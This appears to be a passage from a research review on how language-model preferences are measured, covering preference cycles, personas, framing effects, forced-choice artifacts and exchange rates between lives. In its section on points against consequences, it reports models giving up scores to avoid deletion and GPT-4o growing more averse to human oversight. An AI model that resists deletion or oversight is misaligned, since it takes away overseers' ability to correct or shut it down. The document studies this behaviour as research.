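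The bracketed part is the Bradley-Terry formula with coin tosses mixed in. If one ordering has a weight of 0.75 and favors $i$ in 90 percent of replies, and another has a weight of 0.25 and favors $i$ in 20 percent, the model favors $i$ in 72.5 percent of replies overall.

The fit allows up to five orderings but starts by assuming that few are needed. Chawla and colleagues summarize the result as an effective number of components. Two orderings count as 2 if they are equally weighted, but as about 1.4 if their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, because the second then contributes little. The last column of the table shows the typical excess shortfall on the moral dilemmas for comparison.

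| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives | Excess shortfall, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.086 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 | 0.026 |
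| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 | 0.078 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.

Describing Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas takes one preference ordering, while describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's takes almost five. Gemma 4's ordering ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The researchers also fitted orderings to answers from human players, where several are expected because the data come from many people. About 59 percent of the human weight went to an ordering fairly close to Gemma 4's (a rank correlation of 0.68). Another 26 percent went to one that favors doctors and executives, and the rest went to a third ordering unrelated to Gemma 4's.

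Aggregate comparisons between models can hide this structure. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS rank the characters differently overall, but some of their component orderings agree. There are also pairs of models that agree overall even though some of their component orderings conflict.

The best evidence for the mixture is its performance on new pairs. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. It did little or no better on jokes. They attribute this to the joke answers coming from nearly one ordering, but their table lists more than one for five of the seven models.

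The counts are hard to take literally. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so the fit may be using every available component to absorb whatever a simpler model misses. In tests on artificial data with a known answer, recovery was also less reliable with five components than with fewer. The counts also have little to do with the violations that motivated them. On the moral dilemmas, the mixture fits only one ordering for Gemma 4 and nearly four for GPT-OSS, but Gemma 4 violates strong stochastic transitivity more, so the mixture does not explain Gemma 4's violations.

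Other processes can produce the same pooled numbers. The 80-to-20 model described earlier switches between two opposed orderings. A model with one firm ordering that answers at random in 40 percent of its replies would also produce an 80-to-20 split, since half of its random answers would match its ordering. The fit uses only the total wins for each pair, so it would be the same for both models.

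A single chooser who weighs several qualities can also look like a group of choosers with different preference orderings. Shah and colleagues give the example of a buyer comparing four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter. The buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10, and otherwise decides mainly by comfort, which ranks the cars in the same order. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 choices, and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8. If each car had one score and a larger gap in scores made the choice more reliable, the gap between 1 and 2 would have to exceed the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both means that car 1 should beat car 3 more reliably than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in 7 of 8 choices, while car 2 always beats car 4. Because no single set of scores fits these choices, a mixture model may well add components,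 even though the buyer has one ordering and never violates strong stochastic transitivity.

A single chooser can have cyclic preferences too. If the three orderings in the voting table are rankings by price, comfort and safety, a buyer who always picks the car that is better on two of the three will produce the same cycle. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have explained intransitive choices by multiple qualities and by correlated errors, and that their own method can't distinguish correlated errors from several orderings. A more direct test would put many comparisons into one conversation. If the model draws an ordering and keeps to it, its answers within a conversation should be more consistent than answers from different conversations. This result would still need careful interpretation, because the earlier answers would be in the model's context and it might copy their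 pattern.

### Several orderings of facts

The larger difficulty is that the factual questions also yield several components. Four of the seven models need at least two components for the cities, and four need about two or more for the half-lives. But there is only one correct ordering of cities by population, and nobody would say that a model holds rival values about it.

Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41 percent, rank it third, nearly level with New York. The dominant component ranks it 41st out of 50. Qwen 2.5 14B has a similar problem with Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items structured confusion, and distinguish them from the value pluralism they see in the moral dilemmas.

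That distinction is based on the kind of question, not on the fit. The same confusion could affect moral questions. A model that sometimes misread "Which person should be sacrificed?" as asking whom to save would produce a second ordering that is the reverse of the first. Gemma 3 12B's components look more like confusion than a moral view, since one of them corresponds to saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller. It is still unclear whether such patterns in the answers reflect values, and the researchers say the components need independent validation, for example from the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

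The results also do not show that more capable models have fewer orderings. Between Gemma 3 12B and the newer, larger Gemma 4 31B, the count fell from 1.93 to 1.00 on the moral dilemmas but rose from 1.00 to 3.12 on the jokes. The excess shortfalls changed more consistently, falling between the older and newer models in six of the seven Gemma and Qwen comparisons that the published table allows. The exception was the excess for Qwen's moral answers, which more than doubled. Two pairs of models provide limited evidence, but it slightly supports the view that violations become smaller as models improve.

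### Personas

If a model can answer from different preference orderings, researchers should be able to bring them out on purpose. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with personas, which are characters that a prompt tells the model to adopt. They had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing the tasks from a pool of 6,000, and fitted separate utilities for the default assistant and each of six personas. The personas included a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort and an evil character who enjoys cruelty.

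The resulting rankings had little in common. The highest correlation between any two was 0.51, and the evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. Some of this difference is by design, because the researchers grouped 15 trial personas by their preferences and took one from each group, and the prompts specify what each character likes. The experiment therefore shows that one network can produce very different rankings when prompted to, but not that it moves between them without such prompts. The default seems fairly stable, since utilities measured with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" correlated at 0.975 with those measured without a persona prompt.

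To study how the network produces these rankings, Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the assistant's utilities from Gemma's activations, then applied it while the model played other characters. If the probe detected only what the assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The correlation was instead weakly positive, at 0.243.

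Changing the activations had a much stronger effect. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations on one task's text and subtracted it from those on the other's. Across the six personas, the probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, depending on which task received the addition. This could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, against its own prompt. So the personas in Gemma rank tasks differently but share some of the mechanism that turns a ranking into a choice.

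This is closer to one valuation mechanism whose results depend on the persona the model is playing than to a parliament in which each member has a separate vote. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a fixed set of preferences underneath all the personas, as some writers on language models have suggested, and found no clear sign of one. Each probe was biased toward the persona that supplied its training data, with no special bias toward the default assistant.

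The sharing may not extend to other models. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, steering with the probe did not control choices in the same way. The researchers also retrained that model to be a sadist, which puts the character into the network's weights instead of the prompt. Probe predictions hardly transferred between the sadist and the assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may have to represent its personas in a common space, while a larger one can keep them apart. If so, greater capability could make a model's characters more separate. But the retrained sadist differs from the prompted personas in how it was created as well as in model size. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into the weights.

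### Changes of setting

A model's preferences can change even when nobody assigns it a persona. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices as part of a larger task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. They compared the results with those from asking the question on its own. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including "better vibes" and life expectancy.

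For each model, Trhlik and colleagues tested 60 combinations of a trait and two settings to see whether the model chose differently in the two settings. Chance alone would make about three of the 60 differences significant. The number of significant differences was 15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for Mistral Small 4, 21 for a Qwen3 model, 22 for Llama 3.3 70B and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The count was lowest for the smallest model and highest for the strongest, and the researchers suggest that sensitivity to context rises with capability.

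This would not contradict a fall in preference cycles, because a model can become more consistent within each setting and less consistent between settings. But it would limit what a coherence score from a bare question can predict about behavior in other settings. The trend is uncertain because there are only five models and the number of significant results depends partly on noise. The same small shift is more likely to reach significance in a model that answers steadily than in an erratic one.

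A second experiment measured utilities for 50 outcomes. The broad order of categories stayed the same across settings, but rankings within categories changed. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also changed, by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a model that valued one life in one region as much as ten in another might value it as much as about 25 in a different setting.

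In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked more models, 30 in total, to choose between \$20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to \$500,000, in ten years. Each model answered 960 prompts, which varied the size of the later sum, the order and labels of the options, the deadline, if any, by which the money had to arrive, and the framing. Some of the eight framings described the decision as a personal choice, for example, and others as a committee's. The share of long-term choices moved by more than 20 percentage points between framings in some models and hardly at all in others.

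That spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of eight figures, so some of it would appear by chance. One framing also emphasizes long-term thinking, and a model that responds by waiting for the larger sum is only following the prompt. The wide variation between models is still informative, because they were all given the same framings.

With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time, so it is the sensible choice. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose it in 95 to 100 percent of cases, whereas Qwen3-4B did so in 24 percent. When the question gave no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 took the later sum over 90 percent of the time regardless of the order in which the options were listed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took it 94 percent of the time when it was listed second, but only 17 percent when it was listed first. A capable model can therefore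 be almost perfectly consistent when only one option meets a deadline and still have no stable preference when no deadline is given.

A model can prefer different things in different settings and still be coherent. Someone who orders red wine with steak and white wine with fish has one consistent set of preferences over whole meals. Similarly, a model that ranks countries differently in an essay and a video script may have one consistent ranking for essays and another for scripts. These differences are contradictions only if the setting shouldn't matter. It is fair to expect the same answer in every setting when the question is how many lives to trade for how many others, but less so when the question is which country has better vibes. The video script also has the model write in the user's voice, so its answers may express the preferences of an imagined speaker.

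### Points against consequences

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude from their game, which set points against consequences such as deletion or free time, that current models lack a unified preference structure. The five combinations of model and consequence that they judged coherent make up 10.4 percent of the 48, and the 26 without a trade-off make up 54.2 percent. (Their introduction gives 8.3 percent as the coherent share. That is four out of 48, the number in the second of their two coherent categories, so the introduction probably omits the single case in the first.)

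A model that always takes the top score is following the instruction to maximize points, and its choices fit one simple ranking. In 14 of the 26 cases without a trade-off, the choices didn't vary with the severity of the consequence. A model that chooses this way may give the consequences no weight or treat them as unreal, but it isn't inconsistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo also showed no trade-off, but its choices mostly varied without any clear relation to severity.

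The remaining 17 combinations show how much the 10.4 percent depends on the rules. In all of them, the model responded to severity strongly enough for the second coherent category, but too irregularly to qualify. A single reversal across the 11 levels of severity could be enough to disqualify a combination, and chance can produce a reversal here, as it can on the ladder test. GPT-4o's response to the risk of deletion counts as weak because it was irregular, even though it covered the full range from 0 to 100 percent.

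Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided harm only to keep earning points. They repeated the game but told the models this was the final round, which should remove that motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, while GPT-4o became more averse to human oversight, the opposite of what that motive would produce. For GPT-5, the effect of restricting its capabilities was no longer significant, which the researchers take as partial support for the motive. But the estimated effect fell only from 0.20 to 0.16, and the final-round test used 10 replies per level instead of the original 50. The smaller sample alone could explain the loss of significance.

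The researchers infer from the uneven responses that separate mechanisms handle different threats. The networks may work that way, but a single preference ordering can also produce uneven responses. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored threats of shutdown but gave up the top score as soon as there was any chance of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it up only when the chance of deletion reached 50 percent. Each pattern fits a single ordering that values points highly and avoiding deletion more, with the two models differing in how much risk of deletion they accept for points.

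## Whether the question format produces the preferences

Most of the preference rankings described so far come from questions that make a model pick one of two options. A model with no view about kayaks and horses must still pick one, so a forced choice can create a preference as well as reveal an existing one. Forced choices seem to create preferences mainly where the model's own preference is weak or absent. Strong preferences tend to stay the same when the format changes, but finer results, such as the finding that GPT-4o trades about ten American lives for one Japanese life, often don't.

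### Position bias and order averaging

Suppose researchers ask four imaginary models to choose between a kayak and a horse, many times with each option listed first. The table shows how often each model picks the kayak.

| Model | Kayak is option A | Kayak is option B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the kayak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
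| Mildly prefers the kayak and favors "A" | 94% | 25% | 60% |

A model that always answers "A" would look certain that it prefers the kayak if the researchers used only the order that lists the kayak first, and certain that it prefers the horse if they used only the reverse order. Averaging the two orders gives it a score of 50 percent, the same as a model that answers at random. The separate results for each order distinguish these two models, but the pooled score used to fit the ranking doesn't.

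The fourth model would pick the kayak 70 percent of the time if it had no position bias, but its bias multiplies the odds of answering "A" by seven. Averaging over the two orders gets the direction of its preference right but understates the strength, at 60 percent. Wang and colleagues' method, which fits a separate term for position bias, would recover the 70 percent if the bias works this way. Under order averaging, a model that lost its position bias would appear to have a stronger preference even if its preference had not changed, which matters for any comparison across levels of capability.

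### Indifference or no preference

Mazeika and colleagues think that a model that always answers "A", whatever the order of the options, is expressing indifference in the only way the question allows. They looked at a few pairs on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no clear preference. GPT-4o often chose "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Each model tended to favor the same letter across these pairs, as it would if it used that letter to mean "no preference".

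Their main evidence comes from fitting utilities with and without order averaging. The averaged version predicted held-out choices markedly better across a wide range of models. They call this strong evidence that position bias is a learned way of signaling neutrality.

The better fit shows that position bias was hiding a more orderly pattern, but not why the bias occurs. Without averaging, each pair on which the model always answers "A" is recorded as a firm preference for whichever outcome was listed first, which adds noise to any ranking. Replacing these entries with 50-50 splits would improve the fit whether the model was indifferent, couldn't compare the outcomes, or ignored them.

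A weak preference could produce nearly the same replies. Suppose a model would choose \$3,000 over a car 73 percent of the time without position bias, but its bias multiplies the odds of answering "A" by 55. It would answer "A" about 99 percent of the time when the money is option A, and about 95 percent of the time when the car is. Twenty replies would seldom reveal the difference, and the pooled score would be about 52 percent.

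Mazeika and colleagues come closest to separating these explanations in an example with GPT-4o. When it had to choose between \$3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to \$10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to \$1,000, it chose the car. Position bias thus appeared at an amount between two others where GPT-4o's preference was clear, so it had not replaced the model's preferences altogether.

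However, Thornley's test for indifference requires a small improvement, and an extra \$7,000 isn't small. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent at \$3,000, it should take the money at \$3,100 and the car at \$2,900. Suppose it instead answers "A" in both orders at every amount from \$2,000 to \$8,000. If it also prefers more money to less, it can't be indifferent at every one of those amounts, so it would have either a preferential gap or a preference too weak to overcome its bias toward "A". Asking about 20 or so amounts would measure how wide the range is. The probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" would help distinguish a weak preference from a gap, because a weak preference should shift them steadily as the sum rises.

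In an online discussion of the study, critics objected more broadly that a person who thinks a question is misconceived may still pick an answer when pressed, and that this answer reveals little about what the person would do in a real case. A defender replied that such arbitrary answers wouldn't fit a consistent ranking. This is a good reply to the claim that the answers are random, but a model could follow one ranking in short A-or-B questions and nowhere else. The study's first author pointed out that economists often use forced choices, and that random utility models already treat an arbitrary pick as indifference. That is true of the scoring, but it assumes that indifference is the right description, which is what the critics dispute.

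### How researchers calculate exchange rates between lives

The dispute matters most for the study's best-known result. To compare the value a model places on different lives, Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes that vary both the number of people saved and their country. They first estimated a utility for each outcome from forced choices in the usual way. For each country $X$, they then fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of people $N$:

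$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person, because $\ln 1$ is 0, and $a_X$ measures how strongly the model's utility depends on the number of people saved. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same utility, so going from 1 life to 2 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. The curves often fitted very well, and the researchers left out any that didn't.

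The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two curves give equal utility. If the two countries have the same slope $a$, the rate is

$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. For religion, the rate was about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. The researchers note that the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly, and they describe the rates as morally concerning biases that only a large set of choices can uncover.

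Even a mild preference can produce a rate of ten. That rate requires an exponent of about 2.3, so if the slope is 0.2, the two curves need to be only 0.46 apart. With the variances from the earlier horse and kayak example, that gap means the model would save a group of Japanese people over an equal number of Americans about 72 percent of the time. If the slope were 0.5, the same gap would give a rate of only 2.5. The rate therefore depends both on how strongly the model responds to the number of people and on how much it favors one country.

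When the slopes differ, the exchange rate varies with the number of lives compared. Suppose Japan has a slope of 0.5 and the United States a slope of 0.4, and the utility of saving one person is higher by 1 for Japan. One Japanese life then equals about 12 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives equal about 3,850, or about 39 each. The researchers combine comparisons in both directions into one reciprocal rate, which would hide this variation.

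It is also unclear how the models interpreted the question. One critic suggested that a model asked which state of the world it prefers may answer which piece of news it would rather hear, not which group it would save. When the critic rewrote each option to also state that the other group dies, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare news against an assumed background, so a different prompt could reasonably give different utilities, and also reported that exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. On either account, the ten-to-one figure isn't a reliable forecast of what GPT-4o would do if it had to ration medical care.

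### Adding a neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the missing neutral option could explain the unequal values. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The five-point scale had a midpoint labeled "No preference", and the four-point scale had no midpoint, so any answer had to favor one country. They tested all 55 pairs of countries in both orders, three times each, and averaged the ratings for each country on a scale from 0 to 1.

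On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the question format, and that treating the answers as evidence of built-in bias risks attributing an effect of the test design to the model.

Their result covers one model and one topic, and it doesn't reproduce the exchange rates. They averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves. The unequal four-point scores therefore confirm that GPT-4o favors some countries when it has to, but not that it does so at a ratio of ten to one.

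A forced choice makes equal valuation hard to express, since even a person who values all lives equally would have to favor someone on a four-point scale. But a neutral answer may not reflect the model's real view, because developers have good reason to train models to answer neutrally when a question compares nationalities. A model could learn to give that answer to any question that looks sensitive and still favor some countries when it allocates something. People can also profess equal treatment in a survey and act otherwise.

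Training doesn't settle the matter, because it shaped the forced answers as well. People also learn their commitment to equality, and that doesn't make it less sincere. The useful question is which of the two patterns predicts the model's behavior in other situations, and neither study measured this for the value of lives.

If GPT-4o valued lives equally and used nationality only to break ties, that would explain both of Khan and colleagues' results, but not an exchange rate of ten. Such a model would save nine American lives over one Japanese life, because that choice isn't a tie. If GPT-4o often saves the one, it isn't merely breaking ties, although the number of lives may have little effect on its choices.

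The neutral option would be more informative if the two groups differed in size. If GPT-4o still answered "No preference" between saving one person from one country and ten from another, it would not be valuing lives equally, since ten equal lives are worth more than one. It would more likely be declining to compare nationalities. If it consistently chose the larger group, whatever the countries, the case for equal valuation would be much stronger.

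### Changes of wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues did check whether their utilities depend on details of the prompt. They repeated the measurement with five kinds of change:

- They translated the questions and outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They reworded the question, for example by asking which choice the model would "select".
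- They replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, or 1 and 2.
- They placed the question after long logs of unrelated software work.

The utilities correlated strongly between versions, far more than randomly generated utilities did. In the software test, the researchers also tracked seven outcomes at ten points as the log got longer. For GPT-4o-mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, which showed little sign of drift. Changing the sampling temperature also made almost no difference to the average utilities, with correlations above 0.99.

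These checks make it unlikely that the overall ranking comes from a quirk of English phrasing or from the letter "A". But every version made the model choose between two outcomes, so the checks don't address the objection about forced choice. They show that results are stable under small changes to one format, but a different format could still give different results.

Utilities over a varied list can also change a good deal and still correlate highly. Suppose 90 percent of the variation in utilities comes from broad differences, such as the gap between an asteroid strike and a fall in poverty, and 10 percent comes from differences between similar outcomes. If a new wording completely reshuffled the similar outcomes but left the broad differences unchanged, the two sets of utilities would still correlate at 0.9. Exchange rates between lives depend on these smaller differences. In the example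 above, a gap of 0.46 was enough for a rate of ten, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. This is consistent with Trhlik and colleagues' finding that broad categories kept their order across writing tasks while exchange rates changed.

The checks also cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two fairly capable models from one developer, so they can't show whether stability increases with capability. To test that, the researchers would have to run the same variations on the smallest models in their sample, where changes of language or label might matter much more.

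### Ratings and prices

In another part of their study, Khan and colleagues gave five leading models from 2024 and early 2025 a set of 180 survey questions about values. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the full text of the answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning of a question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

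They also had the models judge pairs of cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, keeping the content and length the same. There were six contrasts, with 100 pairs for each. The researchers looked at how the models' average preferences changed with the method.

| Change of method | Contrasts with a clear shift ($p < 0.01$) |
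|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 3 of 6 |
| Using a scale with four, five or six points | 4 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or only a rating | 3 of 6 |

Separate ratings clustered closer to neutral than direct comparisons did, which suggests that putting two options side by side can magnify a small difference between them. But the letters were deliberately similar, and an employer might reasonably have no preference about an applicant's tone. The question format should have much less effect on a model's preference between very different options, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike.

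Unlike choices and ratings, prices test whether a model's answers agree in size as well as direction. Ford and colleagues described a user's tastes to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. They asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. They also presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to leave the user indifferent between the two.

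For example, if the user would pay up to \$400 for a flight listed at \$350 and up to \$460 for one listed at \$380, the second is the better deal by \$30, so the model should say that the second flight's price could rise by \$30 before the user became indifferent between the two. Ford and colleagues made 48 comparisons of this kind for each model and collected 15 replies to each question.

The two methods gave clearly different amounts in 42 to 88 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favored opposite items in only 2 to 13 percent. For GPT-5.5, the amounts differed in 40 of 48 comparisons and the preference reversed in one. The format therefore seems to affect how much better one item is rated much more than which item is preferred. Many of the remaining comparisons may have been too close to show which item was preferred, so the true rate of reversals could be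 higher.

Claude Opus 4.8, one of the more capable models, had the most reversals, with six. On hotels, after the researchers fitted the best possible set of values, the typical error was 19 to 20 percent of the price for the three commercial models and 23 to 45 percent for the three open-weight ones. There was no such division on flights, and six models are too few to establish a trend.

These judgments concern a described user's preferences, not the model's own, and Ford and colleagues didn't compare prices with A-or-B choices. Their results are still a reason for caution about exchange rates, which also depend on the size of differences, not just their direction.

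### Open-ended answers

Evidence from open-ended answers is mixed. On Mazeika and colleagues' open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time, a fairly good but imperfect match with their forced choices. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes earlier studies that disagree about the effect of closed questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers became more random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the answer options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural patterns were stronger when models could answer freely, while Moore and colleagues found that multiple-choice and open-ended answers were fairly consistent.

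These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Correcting for order removes an artificial preference, so answers look more random. Free text can make a real pattern clearer by letting a model express a view that the options didn't include, but it can also let the model avoid taking a side. In one small check that *GYROval* cites, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favored neither side.

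Some results hold when the question format changes. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose one of three ways to handle its emotions. More conscientious characters were less likely to express what they really felt. When the researchers replaced the three-way choice with separate ratings from 1 to 5, this relationship remained, with a correlation of −0.516. Relationships that were weak in the first format were also weak in the second, though their sizes varied somewhat. The experiment shows that ratings and choices can agree, but because GPT-5.4 was playing characters described in a prompt, it doesn't show that the model's own preferences are stable.

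### Letting models say that it depends

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of forced choice so far. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, drawing the pairs from 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They also gave the models 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which these values conflict. In one version of each test the model had to choose a side, and in the other it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

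When the models could decline to choose between abstract values, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 percent to 100 percent. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose a side, some small Mistral models almost never chose one, and Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70 percent of the time. A forced-choice format would have recorded a preference in place of each neutral answer.

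Someone who says that the choice between truthfulness and privacy depends on the situation may have a firm preference in every particular situation, so "depends" doesn't imply indifference. A fitted utility model can represent indifference with two equal scores, but it can't represent a request for more information, so scoring such an answer as 50-50 would misdescribe it.

Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values once from the abstract questions and once from the dilemmas, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. (Both tests measure stated preferences because the dilemmas are hypothetical, although the researchers call the dilemma choices revealed preferences.) When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both tests, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions and the researchers ranked only the values it chose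 between. The correlation also rose for most other models.

This is fairly good evidence that forced choice captures existing preferences but also adds noise. The preferences a model states when it is free to decline carry over to the dilemmas, while those it states only when forced to choose seem to add mostly noise. However, allowing neutral answers can leave too little data. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that answers neutrally on 90 percent of them leaves only 12 pairs to rank all 16 values. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, agreement fell to near zero or below for many models, probably because too few choices remained.

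The format also changed the relationship with capability. For the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether the two rankings agreed more closely in more capable models.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation with capability | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | −0.04 | 0.88 |

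Only the middle combination shows a rise. It may be the most informative of the three, since it removes the weakest abstract preferences and keeps a full set of choices in the dilemmas. But it is also the best of three attempts with 16 models, and the ordinary correlation for the same data is a less convincing 0.42 ($p = 0.11$). A study using only forced choices would have found no sign that more capable models were more consistent across the two tests.

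## Whether capability itself drives the trend

More capable models gave more coherent answers in both of the main studies, but a correlation across models doesn't show that capability made their preferences more coherent. More careful answering, weaker position bias or newer training methods could produce the same correlation.

### How answering errors produce cycles

Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three options, A over B over C, and each answer departs from it with probability $e$, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways. The model can follow its ranking on A against B and on B against C but then pick C over A, which has probability $(1-e)^2e$. Or it can depart from its ranking on the first two pairs and follow it on the third, which has probability $e^2(1-e)$. All other combinations of answers form a ranking, though sometimes the wrong one. The total is

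$$P(\text{cycle}) = (1-e)^2e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

| Error rate $e$ | Cyclic triads | Repeated answers that disagree | Average distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 16% | 32% | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 4.75% | 9.5% | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | about 1% | about 2% | 0.49 |

The ranking is the same in every row. A model whose error rate fell from 0.20 to 0.01 would produce about one sixteenth as many cycles and appear to have much stronger preferences, even though it had only become better at reading two descriptions and giving the right letter. Benchmarks reward the same skill. MMLU, for example, also asks for the letter of an option, so its scores would probably correlate with cycle rates even if every model's ranking were equally orderly.

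The disagreement column can help check whether cycles come from noise. Two independent answers to the same question disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, exactly twice the cycle rate. Real errors are more common when two options are close, which usually makes the cycle rate less than half the disagreement rate. In the earlier Thurstonian example with means of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4, about 4 percent of triads are cyclic, while half the disagreement rate is almost 10 percent. A cycle rate well above half the disagreement rate would therefore suggest something other than noise, provided the repeated questions also shuffle the order of the options. Wang and colleagues' question experiment can't be used for this check because it includes each of its 900 pairs only once.

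In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster measured how position bias varies with how close two options are in value. They had seven open-weight models choose between pairs of investment portfolios, showed each pair in both orders, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of those where the two portfolios had about the same fitted utility.

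If researchers shuffle the order of the options, a choice that depends only on position contradicts the ranking half the time. The three figures then correspond to error rates of 0, 7 and 21 percent. If errors are independent, these produce cycle rates of roughly 0, 6.5 and 17 percent. The same models could look almost perfectly coherent on one test and fairly incoherent on another with more close pairs.

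### Removing the models with strong position bias

Position bias contributes to their cycle rates, so Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was at least 200 Elo points. At 200 points, the favored position wins about 76 percent of choices between equally attractive options.

| Cycle rate against capability | Models | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
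| Questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 | −0.65 |
| Questions, without strong position bias | 14 | −0.60 ($p = 0.02$) | −0.43 ($p = 0.13$) |
| Occupational tasks, without strong position bias | 13 | −0.25 ($p = 0.42$) | −0.22 ($p = 0.48$) |

On questions, the ordinary correlation changes little. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, falls further, so a few models with extreme scores probably account for much of the remaining trend. On occupational tasks, the correlation for these 13 models is −0.25, considerably weaker than the −0.41 to −0.63 found for all 20 models across six alternative measures, including release date. But its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the 13 models could have no trend on these tasks, or one as strong as the trend on questions.

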